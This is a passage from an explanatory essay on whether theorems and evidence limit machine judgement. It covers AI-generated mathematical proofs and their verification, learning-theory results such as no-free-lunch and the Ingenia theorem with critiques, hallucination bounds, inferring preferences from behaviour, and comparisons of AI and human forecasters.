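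Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the mathematics manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. A company representative said that OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

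About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This check is very strong evidence that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement expresses the original problem. In September, OpenAI had published a Lean proof with its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper, Hindustan Times reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper.

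Some later results have been checked more closely. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists examined whether roughly a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, remains open. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs of a 1979 conjecture in complexity theory. Anthropic's proof passed checks by three separately written programs, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* found no public record of a full review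 by mathematicians.

This does not logically refute Lucas and Penrose, because every theorem that Lean accepts is a theorem of a formal system, and their argument concerned truths that such a system cannot prove. But it makes their argument matter much less, because much of what mathematicians spend their careers trying to prove lies inside formal systems, and machines are now finding proofs there that people had failed to find. Dean and Naibo's main claim holds up better, because most of the problems given to the model led to no published result.

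Success in mathematics doesn't by itself show practical judgement. The model had a definite statement to prove, and for much of its work a program could check the answer. Judgement mattered more in the work around the proofs, such as choosing questions and explaining results, where the record is mixed. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI slop, Infobae reports, and a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't understand the one on a favourite problem. Some mathematicians suspect that the model chose certain questions itself, since they seemed too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. If so, that might be better evidence of judgement than the proofs, but OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked. It also took five physicists to decide whether a million lines of code expressed the question people had been asking.

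## Theorems about the limits of learning

Undecidability limits all programs, including handwritten ones. Current AI systems get most of their abilities from training on examples, and separate theorems cover what a program can learn from examples. Some critics think these theorems show that no amount of training will produce a machine with human-level abilities.

### No free lunch

In *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), David Wolpert proved that if every possible pattern is equally likely, past cases are no guide to new ones. People call this a "no free lunch" theorem.

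Suppose a doctor knows whether a drug helped two patients and has to predict whether it will help a third. There are eight possible combinations of outcomes for the three patients. One learner expects the third patient to respond like the second, and another expects the opposite.

| First patient | Second patient | Third patient | Expects the same as the second | Expects the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
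| Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | No | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | No | Right | Wrong |

Suppose a learner sees the outcomes of two patients and predicts the outcome of a third. If each patient has one of two possible outcomes, there are eight combinations. Whatever happened to the first two patients, two combinations fit, and they differ on the third patient, so any prediction is right in one and wrong in the other. Every learner is therefore right in four of the eight combinations. Wolpert's theorem extends this to any number of cases. Averaged over all possible combinations of outcomes, even a large neural network predicts unseen cases no better than a coin toss.

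The result depends on giving every labelling the same weight, and almost all labellings have no pattern. Twenty yes-or-no facts can describe 1,048,576 different patients, and there are 2^1,048,576 ways to label them all yes or no. Programs of up to 1,000 binary digits can produce fewer than 2^1,001 of these labellings, a tiny share. In a typical labelling, two patients who differed only in eye colour would be no more likely to respond alike than two patients with nothing in common.

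In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and colleagues (2023) reply that real data has far more pattern than a random labelling, and that neural networks favour simple patterns. They found that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and that language models tended to generate simple sequences even before training. So a single inductive bias, a preference for simplicity, can help in many areas.

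A preference for simple patterns doesn't always help enough. In Hubert Dreyfus's story, an army network meant to recognise tanks learned to recognise the weather instead, which was the simpler pattern. A learner needs assumptions that fit its problem, and Wolpert's theorem implies nothing about whether machines can have them. The theorem also applies to brains. Doctors do better than chance with new patients because evolution, upbringing and training have given them assumptions that fit the world reasonably well. Showing that the limit applies only to machines would require a proof that they can't acquire assumptions as good as people's.

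### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious attempt at a one-sided result in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so some program that behaves like a person must exist, but they deny that anyone could find it by learning from human behaviour in a realistic amount of time.

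Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Her data contains no errors or bias, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues represent a situation s as a string of n binary digits and a behaviour as another string. B is the set of all behaviours, and B_s contains those that people might display in situation s. Dr Ingenia can repeatedly sample pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution D. She has to find a program A, no longer than K digits, for which

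Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n),

where s comes from D. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of random guessing, so A only has to beat chance by ε(n). Her method needn't work every time either, as long as it succeeds with probability of at least δ(n). Both ε and δ must be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large enough. Suppose situations have 100 digits, there are two possible behaviours of which one is human, and d is 2. A would then have to be right only 50.01% of the time, and the method could fail in 9,999 runs out of 10,000. They call this problem AI-by-Learning.

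To show that even this is intractable, they connect it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets samples of pairs (x, y), where x has n digits and y is a single digit, along with a size k and a promise that one of these statements is true:

- Some efficient program of at most k digits always predicts y correctly from x.
- No program of at most k digits is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1.

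If n is 10,000 and γ is one half, the margin above 50% is 1/2^100, which is too small to matter, so the solver in effect has to tell perfection from chance. A cipher gives some idea of how hard this is. A coded message looks like noise to anyone without the key, but a short program containing the key can read it perfectly.

In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. A fast way to solve it would yield fast ways to solve thousands of well-known problems in scheduling, logic and other fields, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no such methods exist. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

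1. Suppose a fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k.
3. Run M on samples many times, and test every program it produces on fresh samples.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program beats chance.

M will very probably find a program that beats chance within a reasonable number of runs if a perfect program exists, and it can't find one if no program beats chance. The whole procedure is fast, so it would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. If that is impossible, M can't exist.

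They call this the Ingenia theorem and draw sweeping conclusions from it. They say that AI systems, however impressive they look, are "decoys" that will be wrong in exponentially many situations, and that rigorous tests will show they behave quite differently from people. They also argue that engineers could not avoid the problem by building language, memory and reasoning separately and then joining them, because if every step were fast, building the whole system would be fast too, which the theorem rules out.

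### Whose behaviour the proof is about

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof goes wrong at step 2. M is supposed to be a method for learning human behaviour, but the proof applies it to pairs of x and y that may have nothing to do with people. M could be excellent at learning what people do and useless at ciphers. Step 4 would then give wrong answers, and there would be no contradiction.

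The proof does work if M must learn from *every* distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, and the appendix to the original paper assumes this. But the theorem is then about learning in general. It shows that some functions are easy to compute but impossible to learn efficiently from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows that the original argument would also apply to tasks that machines can learn. Its mathematics doesn't depend on the data being about people, so one could replace situations with photographs and behaviours with the names of the objects in them. The proof would then show that no method can feasibly learn to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but a neural network learned to do this in 2012. In case ImageNet really is intractable and the engineers were lucky, he adds an obviously easy task, telling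 whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same proof would make this impossible to learn too.

The mistake is like calling one puzzle hard because its general class is NP-hard. Many puzzles in such a class are easy because they have special structure. Human behaviour also has a great deal of structure; for example, nearly all moves in recorded chess games follow the rules of chess. A learning method can exploit such regularities, though nobody has proved that this makes human behaviour as a whole learnable.

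Van Rooij and colleagues restrict D to distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, but Guerzhoy thinks this restriction is far too loose to save the proof, since it still admits strings of gibberish that no person would produce. It also admits data generated by cryptographic functions, and nobody has shown that these arise naturally in human behaviour.

One could try to repair the proof by finding something people do that can't be learned from data. People can follow almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including one that encrypts messages. If the data includes their working, the algorithm may be much easier to learn. If the data leaves out both the working and a secret key, no human or machine could predict the result, so failing to predict it wouldn't be a failure of judgement. A direct repair would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has.

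Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. Convolutional networks succeeded on ImageNet because their inductive bias, the assumption that the same small patterns can appear anywhere in an image, suits photographs. He argues that no theorem rules out finding a bias that suits human behaviour as well, though he allows that nobody may ever find one.

His objection defeats the proof as it stands, because step 2 fails unless M can learn from every such distribution. According to the reference list in Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), a revised version has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem.

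In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest still treat their theorem as established and don't answer the objection. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that even with astronomical resources, technology companies "won't even be able to get close".

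Guerzhoy also argues from evolution. Suppose that no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language, on the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. Then people appeared on Earth by an exponentially unlikely accident. He finds it more reasonable to doubt the assumption. This is a good reply to the claim that no process could produce human-level intelligence, but a weaker reply to a claim about learning from records of behaviour, since evolution did not work from such records.

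Children learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues accept, then children's brains do this by computing, so at least one kind of computational learner can do it. Children have the enormous advantage of starting with a human brain. The difficulty for machines is therefore finding a good enough starting point, and the theorem doesn't show that they can't have one.

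Current language models also appear to meet the theorem's very low standard on ordinary text, though Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail even this. Hardly any random strings of 100 letters are English sentences, while a language model nearly always produces sentences that a person might have written. The theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as n increases, so success at one length doesn't contradict it. For the same reason, the theorem can't show that a machine will fail on a case as long as Mary's medical record.

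Even a sound version would be about imitating people, which is different from judging well. B_s contains whatever people might do in a situation, including their mistakes. A machine could depart from what doctors usually do because it found a better prescription, as AlphaGo departed from human play with move 37.

### Errors in language models

Other theorems concern "hallucinations", which are plausible but false statements produced by a language model. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that for any computable language model there is some computable set of correct answers that it won't always give. The proof pairs every model on a list with a question it must get wrong. This is again a worst case, so it doesn't establish how common the errors will be. The paper's definition also counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, even an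 admission that the model doesn't know.

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) proved something more informative in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their result links how often a model generates errors to how well it can recognise them. Take a question with V valid answers and E wrong ones. One can turn the model into a classifier by accepting an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/E and rejecting it otherwise. Now test this classifier on a mixture, half of it valid answers from the training distribution and half wrong answers chosen at random. If the classifier's error rate is e, the model's own rate of generating errors, r, satisfies

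r ≥ 2e − V/E − δ.

Here δ measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted answers and their total probability in the training data. The proof assumes the training data contains no false answers, which favors the model.

The bound follows from the two ways the classifier can fail. If it accepts a wrong answer, the model gives that answer a probability above 1/E, so the model will sometimes generate it. If it rejects valid answers that are common in the data, a well-calibrated model must still give all the rejected answers together about the same total probability as they have in the data. The valid ones among them have a combined probability of at most V/E, because each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest of the total must belong to wrong answers.

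Birthdays are a good example because there is no pattern for working them out. A model that knows nothing about somebody's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are wrong, so every date falls below the threshold of 1/364 and the classifier rejects them all. It classifies all the wrong dates correctly but also rejects the valid one, which makes e one half. The model is perfectly calibrated in the required sense, so δ is zero, and the bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A date picked at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is almost exactly the same rate.

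Kalai and colleagues also show that the error rate on such facts depends on what fraction of them appear only once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. More computing power won't help it guess those dates, just as a person couldn't guess a date they had never heard.

But neither has to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else. This doesn't contradict the bound, because such a system isn't calibrated to its training data. It replies "I don't know" almost all the time, whereas that reply is rare among written answers to factual questions. That makes δ close to 1, and the right-hand side of the formula falls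 to zero or below. The bound therefore limits models that reproduce the frequencies of their training text, and developers can build systems that don't.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models still guess after training partly because of how people score them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points. A model with confidence p then expects to gain p − 9(1 − p) points by answering, which is positive only if p is above 0.9.

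Abstaining is harder when somebody has to act. Mary's doctor can admit that she doesn't know whether the kidney drug will help, but leaving the prescription as it is would also be a decision, with its own risks. She can order a test, ask a specialist or wait a month, but each option has drawbacks. A system that abstained whenever it was unsure would make few false statements, which are all the theorem concerns, but it might still be a poor doctor.

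### Inferring what people want

When the doctor is unsure what Mary wants, she can watch what Mary does and ask her about it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't determine what someone wants from behaviour alone, however much of it they see.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person's behaviour, π, as the result of a reward function R and a planner p. R represents how much the person values each outcome. The planner turns those values into actions, including any mistakes the person tends to make, which gives π = p(R). The observer sees only π. Many combinations of R and p produce the same π, so the observer cannot tell from behaviour alone which combination is the person's.

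Suppose Mary's doctor offers her a statin and she declines. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of taking it | Value of declining | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't want it | 0 | 1 | Picks the option she values more |
| She wants it but chooses badly | 1 | 0 | Picks the option she values less |
| She doesn't mind either way | 0 | 0 | Declines new drugs out of habit |

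All three explanations predict that Mary will decline the drug, but they call for different responses. If she doesn't want it, her doctor should respect that, and if she wants it but chooses badly, the doctor should probably try to help her change her mind. Watching her make a thousand other choices wouldn't rule out either of these explanations. If we reverse the sign of everything she values and assume that she always picks the worst option, the predictions stay the same. With a suitable planner, any set of goals fits any behaviour.

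Armstrong and Mindermann proved that Occam's razor, the common scientific practice of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, doesn't help here. The theory that Mary always chooses perfectly and the theory that she always chooses as badly as possible differ by little more than a minus sign, and both are about as simple as any account of her behaviour can be. A realistic account is probably more complicated. It might say that she mostly knows what she wants but worries too much about rare side effects and sometimes forgets her tablets. A strict preference for simplicity may well favour an absurd account over this one.

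They conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that observation can't supply all of these. People seem to have such assumptions from an early age. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), Andrew Meltzoff let 18-month-old children watch an adult try to pull a toy dumbbell apart and fail because his hands slipped. The children had never seen anyone succeed, but they usually pulled it apart. Children who watched a mechanical device make the same movements did this much less often. To respond to the adult as they did, the children had to treat the slip as an error and the separated dumbbell as the goal, although his behaviour alone would equally fit an adult who wanted his hands to slip.

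Adults can also ask people about their goals. But what Mary says is also behaviour, and the doctor can infer her goals from it only by assuming that she is mostly sincere and knows what she wants. These assumptions tend to work because the doctor and Mary have similar bodies and fears, and grew up among people who talk about wishes and mistakes in much the same way. They can fail when two people are very different, so the limit applies to people as well as machines, though people usually start with a better guess.

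A machine could get many of the same assumptions from its designers or from text. People often write things like "I meant to call her, but I forgot", which distinguishes a goal from a mistake. A language model that takes such remarks roughly at face value goes beyond what behaviour alone can prove, and this is consistent with the theorem. But the theorem does imply that if the assumptions are wrong for a particular person, observing more of her behaviour may not reveal the error.

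This matters when interpreting Mary's calm about dying. One doctor might see it as a settled view that should guide the prescription, while another might see it as a sign of low mood that she would later regret acting on. They could talk to her for longer, ask her friends, or see whether she says the same thing next month. But this evidence would lead them to agree only if they already had similar ideas of what a settled view looks like, and a machine would need some such idea too.

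## The view that the ceiling lies in the world and binds people too

Even a doctor who knew exactly what Mary wanted couldn't know whether a blood-pressure tablet would save her from a stroke. Some researchers think many important decisions are like this. They expect machines to match good human judges and perhaps beat them, but not by much, because the outcomes are so hard for anyone to predict.

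The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known proponents of this view. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that machines far surpass people at chess, but they think few real-world tasks expose human limitations as much as chess does. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

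*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025 in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, says that many limits on the power of AI systems are external to those systems, so an AI couldn't remove them by improving its own design. It says these limits *should* be external too, so its argument evidently rests on more than unpredictability. The guide doesn't claim that progress will stop at the advanced AI it describes. It leaves open what comes after that and accepts that parts of its framework may eventually have to be revised.

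### How much room there is above a good forecaster

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, shows why a machine might have little to gain. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave an event and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecast is f, the expected score is

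q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The term q(1 − q) is irreducible uncertainty, which remains even for someone who knows the true chance. Better learning can remove only the other term, (f − q)². For an event with a true chance of 70%, the expected scores are:

| Forecast | Irreducible part | Removable part | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
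| 50% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect machine would reduce the error score of a person who says 60% by less than 5%, but it would reduce the score of someone who says 30% by more than 40%. The world's uncertainty limits how low anyone's score can go, but it doesn't ensure that people get close to that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore also depends on good human judges already being close to it, which varies with the task. Simple statistical rules have often predicted better than experts, so in some fields the experts were not close.

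### Predicting children's lives

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues set up the Fragile Families Challenge, a large test of how predictable people's lives are, and reported it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The Challenge used a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed their families at the birth and when the children were one, three, five and nine, producing 12,942 variables on 4,242 families.

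The organisers asked for predictions of six things when the child was 15: school grades, grit (perseverance), whether the household had suffered material hardship, whether it had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had done job training. Entrants received the answers for half of the families to learn from, and their final scores were based on families whose answers only the organisers had. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many of them using machine learning.

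The measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every family the average. The best entries reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. They only slightly beat a simple benchmark that Salganik and colleagues had built from four variables, such as the mother's education. The size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the prediction method.

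To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in depth and combined the interviews with a mathematical breakdown of prediction error (*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, 2023). Some of the error is irreducible given the data. Lundberg's example, reported in Nautilus, is a parent who dies after the last survey, which no method could have foreseen from a variable like income. The rest is learning error, which remains when a pattern exists but the algorithm fails to find it. The Challenge left plenty of room for learning error, because teams had the outcomes of only about 2,100 families and six times as many variables. The published version, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), concludes that unpredictability should be expected in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and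 large datasets.

The Challenge is good evidence that a huge file on a family may contain little about its future. But it doesn't show that people face the same limit, because the organisers didn't ask teachers or social workers to predict what would happen to the same children. A teacher who sees a child every day knows things that no survey recorded. This might give her an advantage over an algorithm that had only the file, though not over one that also had her information.

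### AI forecasters against people

Forecasting tournaments compare people and machines more directly, because both answer the same questions about the future and can look for information. The usual human standard is superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

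ForecastBench tests AI systems on two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from data series such as share prices, and market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) records that superforecasters were still ahead in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. By July 2026 the lead had gone, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute thinks market questions are the better test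 of human-like skill, because they often call for judgement about events with no close precedent.

A high p-value is weak evidence of equality, since it can also mean there are too few results to reveal a difference. The Forecasting Research Institute also hasn't collected predictions from superforecasters since 2024. It estimates how they would have done on newer questions, and acknowledges that the estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the machines are being compared with superforecasters' past performance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, since it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, and the institute planned a new human round for the autumn of 2026.

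The market questions have their own problem, because forecasters receive the current market price with each one. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters on the site in August. Among those with enough results to test, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so a program that repeated the price would have looked about as good as either. Narayanan and Kapoor could take this as a sign that the price is already near the floor, but it also makes the market questions a poor measure of anyone's judgement.

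Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI beat people to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of crude oil and whether an outbreak of hantavirus would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

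The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck matters a lot. Two weeks before the end, the leading AI had 660.6 points and the best human 620.6, a lead of about 6%, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). That article calls such tournaments "exhibition results", even though its author works with an AI forecasting company. Not all the world's best forecasters enter, and no question runs for more than about four months.

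Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, called FutureEval, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. It picks the bots by their results on other questions, so that a lucky run on the shared ones can't get a bot into the team. In the spring of 2026 there were 99 shared questions, as Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains. The professionals had three days for each and could discuss it, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the human forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

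100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for the answer that turned out to be right. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages so far:

| Season | Bots' average score | Statistically significant human lead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
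| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots would score −20 if they gave the right answer a probability of 57% when the professionals gave it 70%. They would score −0.26 if they gave it 69.8%. Individual professionals still look better than individual bots, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, but that was down from nine in the spring.

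*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists the essay's forecasting prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will. That is premature if it means that parity with people would be enough. The essay predicted that machines wouldn't *meaningfully outperform* trained people, and a tie with a team of ten professionals is consistent with that. If people are already near the limit of how well anyone can forecast, the bots' scores should now level off around zero, which marks parity. But if there is plenty of room for improvement, the scores should keep rising, which would threaten the essay's prediction. The change between spring and summer is too small to show which is happening.

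Even a levelling-off would be hard to interpret, because the professionals are improving too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which people with an assistant built on an old model, GPT-4 Turbo, forecast 24–28% more accurately. If both teams rely on the same models, they could stay level while both get much better. A tie also wouldn't show how far either side is from the limit, because nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' score of 0.081 was irreducible error.

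### Ways past the floor

The word "irreducible" can mislead, because the floor depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a good forecaster gives a 70% chance to events that are really of two equally common kinds, one with a 95% chance of happening and the other with a 45% chance. If she can't tell which kind she is facing, her expected Brier score is at best 0.21. A forecaster who can tell them apart can achieve an expected score of (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 2, or about 0.148. The extra information removes about 30% of the error that had seemed irreducible.

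*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to the usual division of error into two fixed parts. It begins with Laplace's imaginary intellect, which knows every force and the position of every object and for which "nothing would be uncertain". No machine will know that much, and chaos in the atmosphere makes weather forecasts useless after about 15 days. But a machine can get closer than a person by reading more. *Telling the Future* describes an AI in the Metaculus Cup that read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. People could have found both sources, but few would have taken the time. People have the advantage when the information isn't written down, as when the doctor sees how Mary walks.

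Small advantages can also add up. A contract might cost 60 cents and pay $1 if an event happens, when the true chance is 70%. A buyer who forecasts 70% beats the market by only 0.01 on the Brier score, but she expects to make ten cents on every 60 she spends. If she made a hundred independent bets like this, one after another, and staked a quarter of her money each time, she would typically finish with eight or nine times what she started with.

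Some AI forecasters seem to have done much better than that. A developer at the AI forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, according to Hindustan Times. It was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and traders with records like that tend to have been lucky as well as good. FutureSearch, another such company, made 6% on $100,000 between June and September, a smaller return but less likely to be a fluke picked out from thousands of traders.

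Compounding of this kind requires many decisions that depend on the forecast. If the bank in the card example accepts payments with a fraud risk of up to 18%, learning that a payment's risk is 12% instead of 10% doesn't change its decision. But out of millions of payments, many will fall close to that threshold, so a slightly better fraud detector will save the bank a lot of money. Mary's doctor makes far fewer decisions than the bank, and she might never notice the difference.

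Perhaps the most serious objection is that judging well doesn't always require forecasting well. A chess player doesn't need to predict her opponent's reply if she can reach a position in which every reply loses. Mary's doctor can start a low dose, ask her to come back in a month and stop the tablet if it makes her dizzy, without having predicted the dizziness. A machine that checked on her daily could correct more mistakes than a doctor who sees her monthly, even if their forecasts were equally good. *AI is Not Normal Technology* offers the history of chess as a parallel for how Narayanan and Kapoor's argument may age. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attacks the view, which it attributes to them, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". But chess has fixed rules and no hidden information. Outside games, acting can also make the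 future harder to predict, because rivals respond, and a trader who bets heavily against a wrong price pushes it towards the right one.

Choosing an action also requires forecasting what each option would lead to, which the tournaments mostly leave out. The doctor needs to know what will happen if Mary takes the tablet and if she doesn't. Patients on ten drugs die sooner than patients on two, but mainly because they were sicker to begin with, so a forecaster could predict their deaths very well and still give bad advice about prescriptions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. Experts there thought in November 2026 that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions. They are studying cause and effect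 with Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

### Choices without probabilities

All these calculations assume that there is a probability to estimate, but the economist Frank Knight argued that sometimes there isn't. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), he distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds from theory or from many similar cases, from uncertainty, where the situation is too unlike any other for that. Economists call the latter Knightian uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, while someone who founds a company to sell a new kind of product faces uncertainty.

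AI forecasters will give a number anyway. When Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040, it read websites for five minutes and answered 7%. It had sensible reasons, including the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and the 50 years of failed attempts at a vaccine. A follower of Knight would ask what the 7% refers to, since nobody can run the years to 2040 a thousand times and count how often the rate halves. The usual reply is that it expresses a degree of belief, which one can check by seeing whether about 7% of the events given that probability happen. Nobody has been able to check AI's long-range forecasts this way, because competent AI forecasters are too new.

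There are ways to choose without a single probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior*, set out a rule for someone who can narrow the possibilities down to a set C of distributions but can't choose among them. With x again as the action and u as the payoff, the rule is to choose the x that gives the highest value of

min over F in C of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ).

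In other words, the decision-maker chooses the action whose worst expected payoff across the possible distributions is least bad. Suppose the bank knows only that the risk of fraud is between 5% and 30%, and an insulted customer costs 20. At worst, accepting the payment has an expected payoff of −28.6 and declining it −19, so a bank following this rule would decline. A bank that used the midpoint of 17.5% would accept, because accepting would then have an expected payoff of −15.85 and declining −16.5.

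Simpler rules can work too. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 elaborate models for choosing investments with the rule of splitting the money equally. None of the models was consistently better on seven data sets. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer cites results like this as evidence that rules of thumb can be the best response to an uncertain world. But a computer can split money equally as easily as a person can, and it can apply the worst-case rule much more easily.

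Knight thought that people in business mostly form an estimate by intuition and act on it, and he saw profit as the reward for doing this well. If some founders do better than luck would explain, their intuition must respond to signs that were there beforehand. A machine with access to the same signs might learn to use them, though it could lack enough examples. If founders don't do better than luck would explain, people have no method here that machines lack, only a willingness to act, and founders may seem skilled because we hear mostly from those who succeeded.

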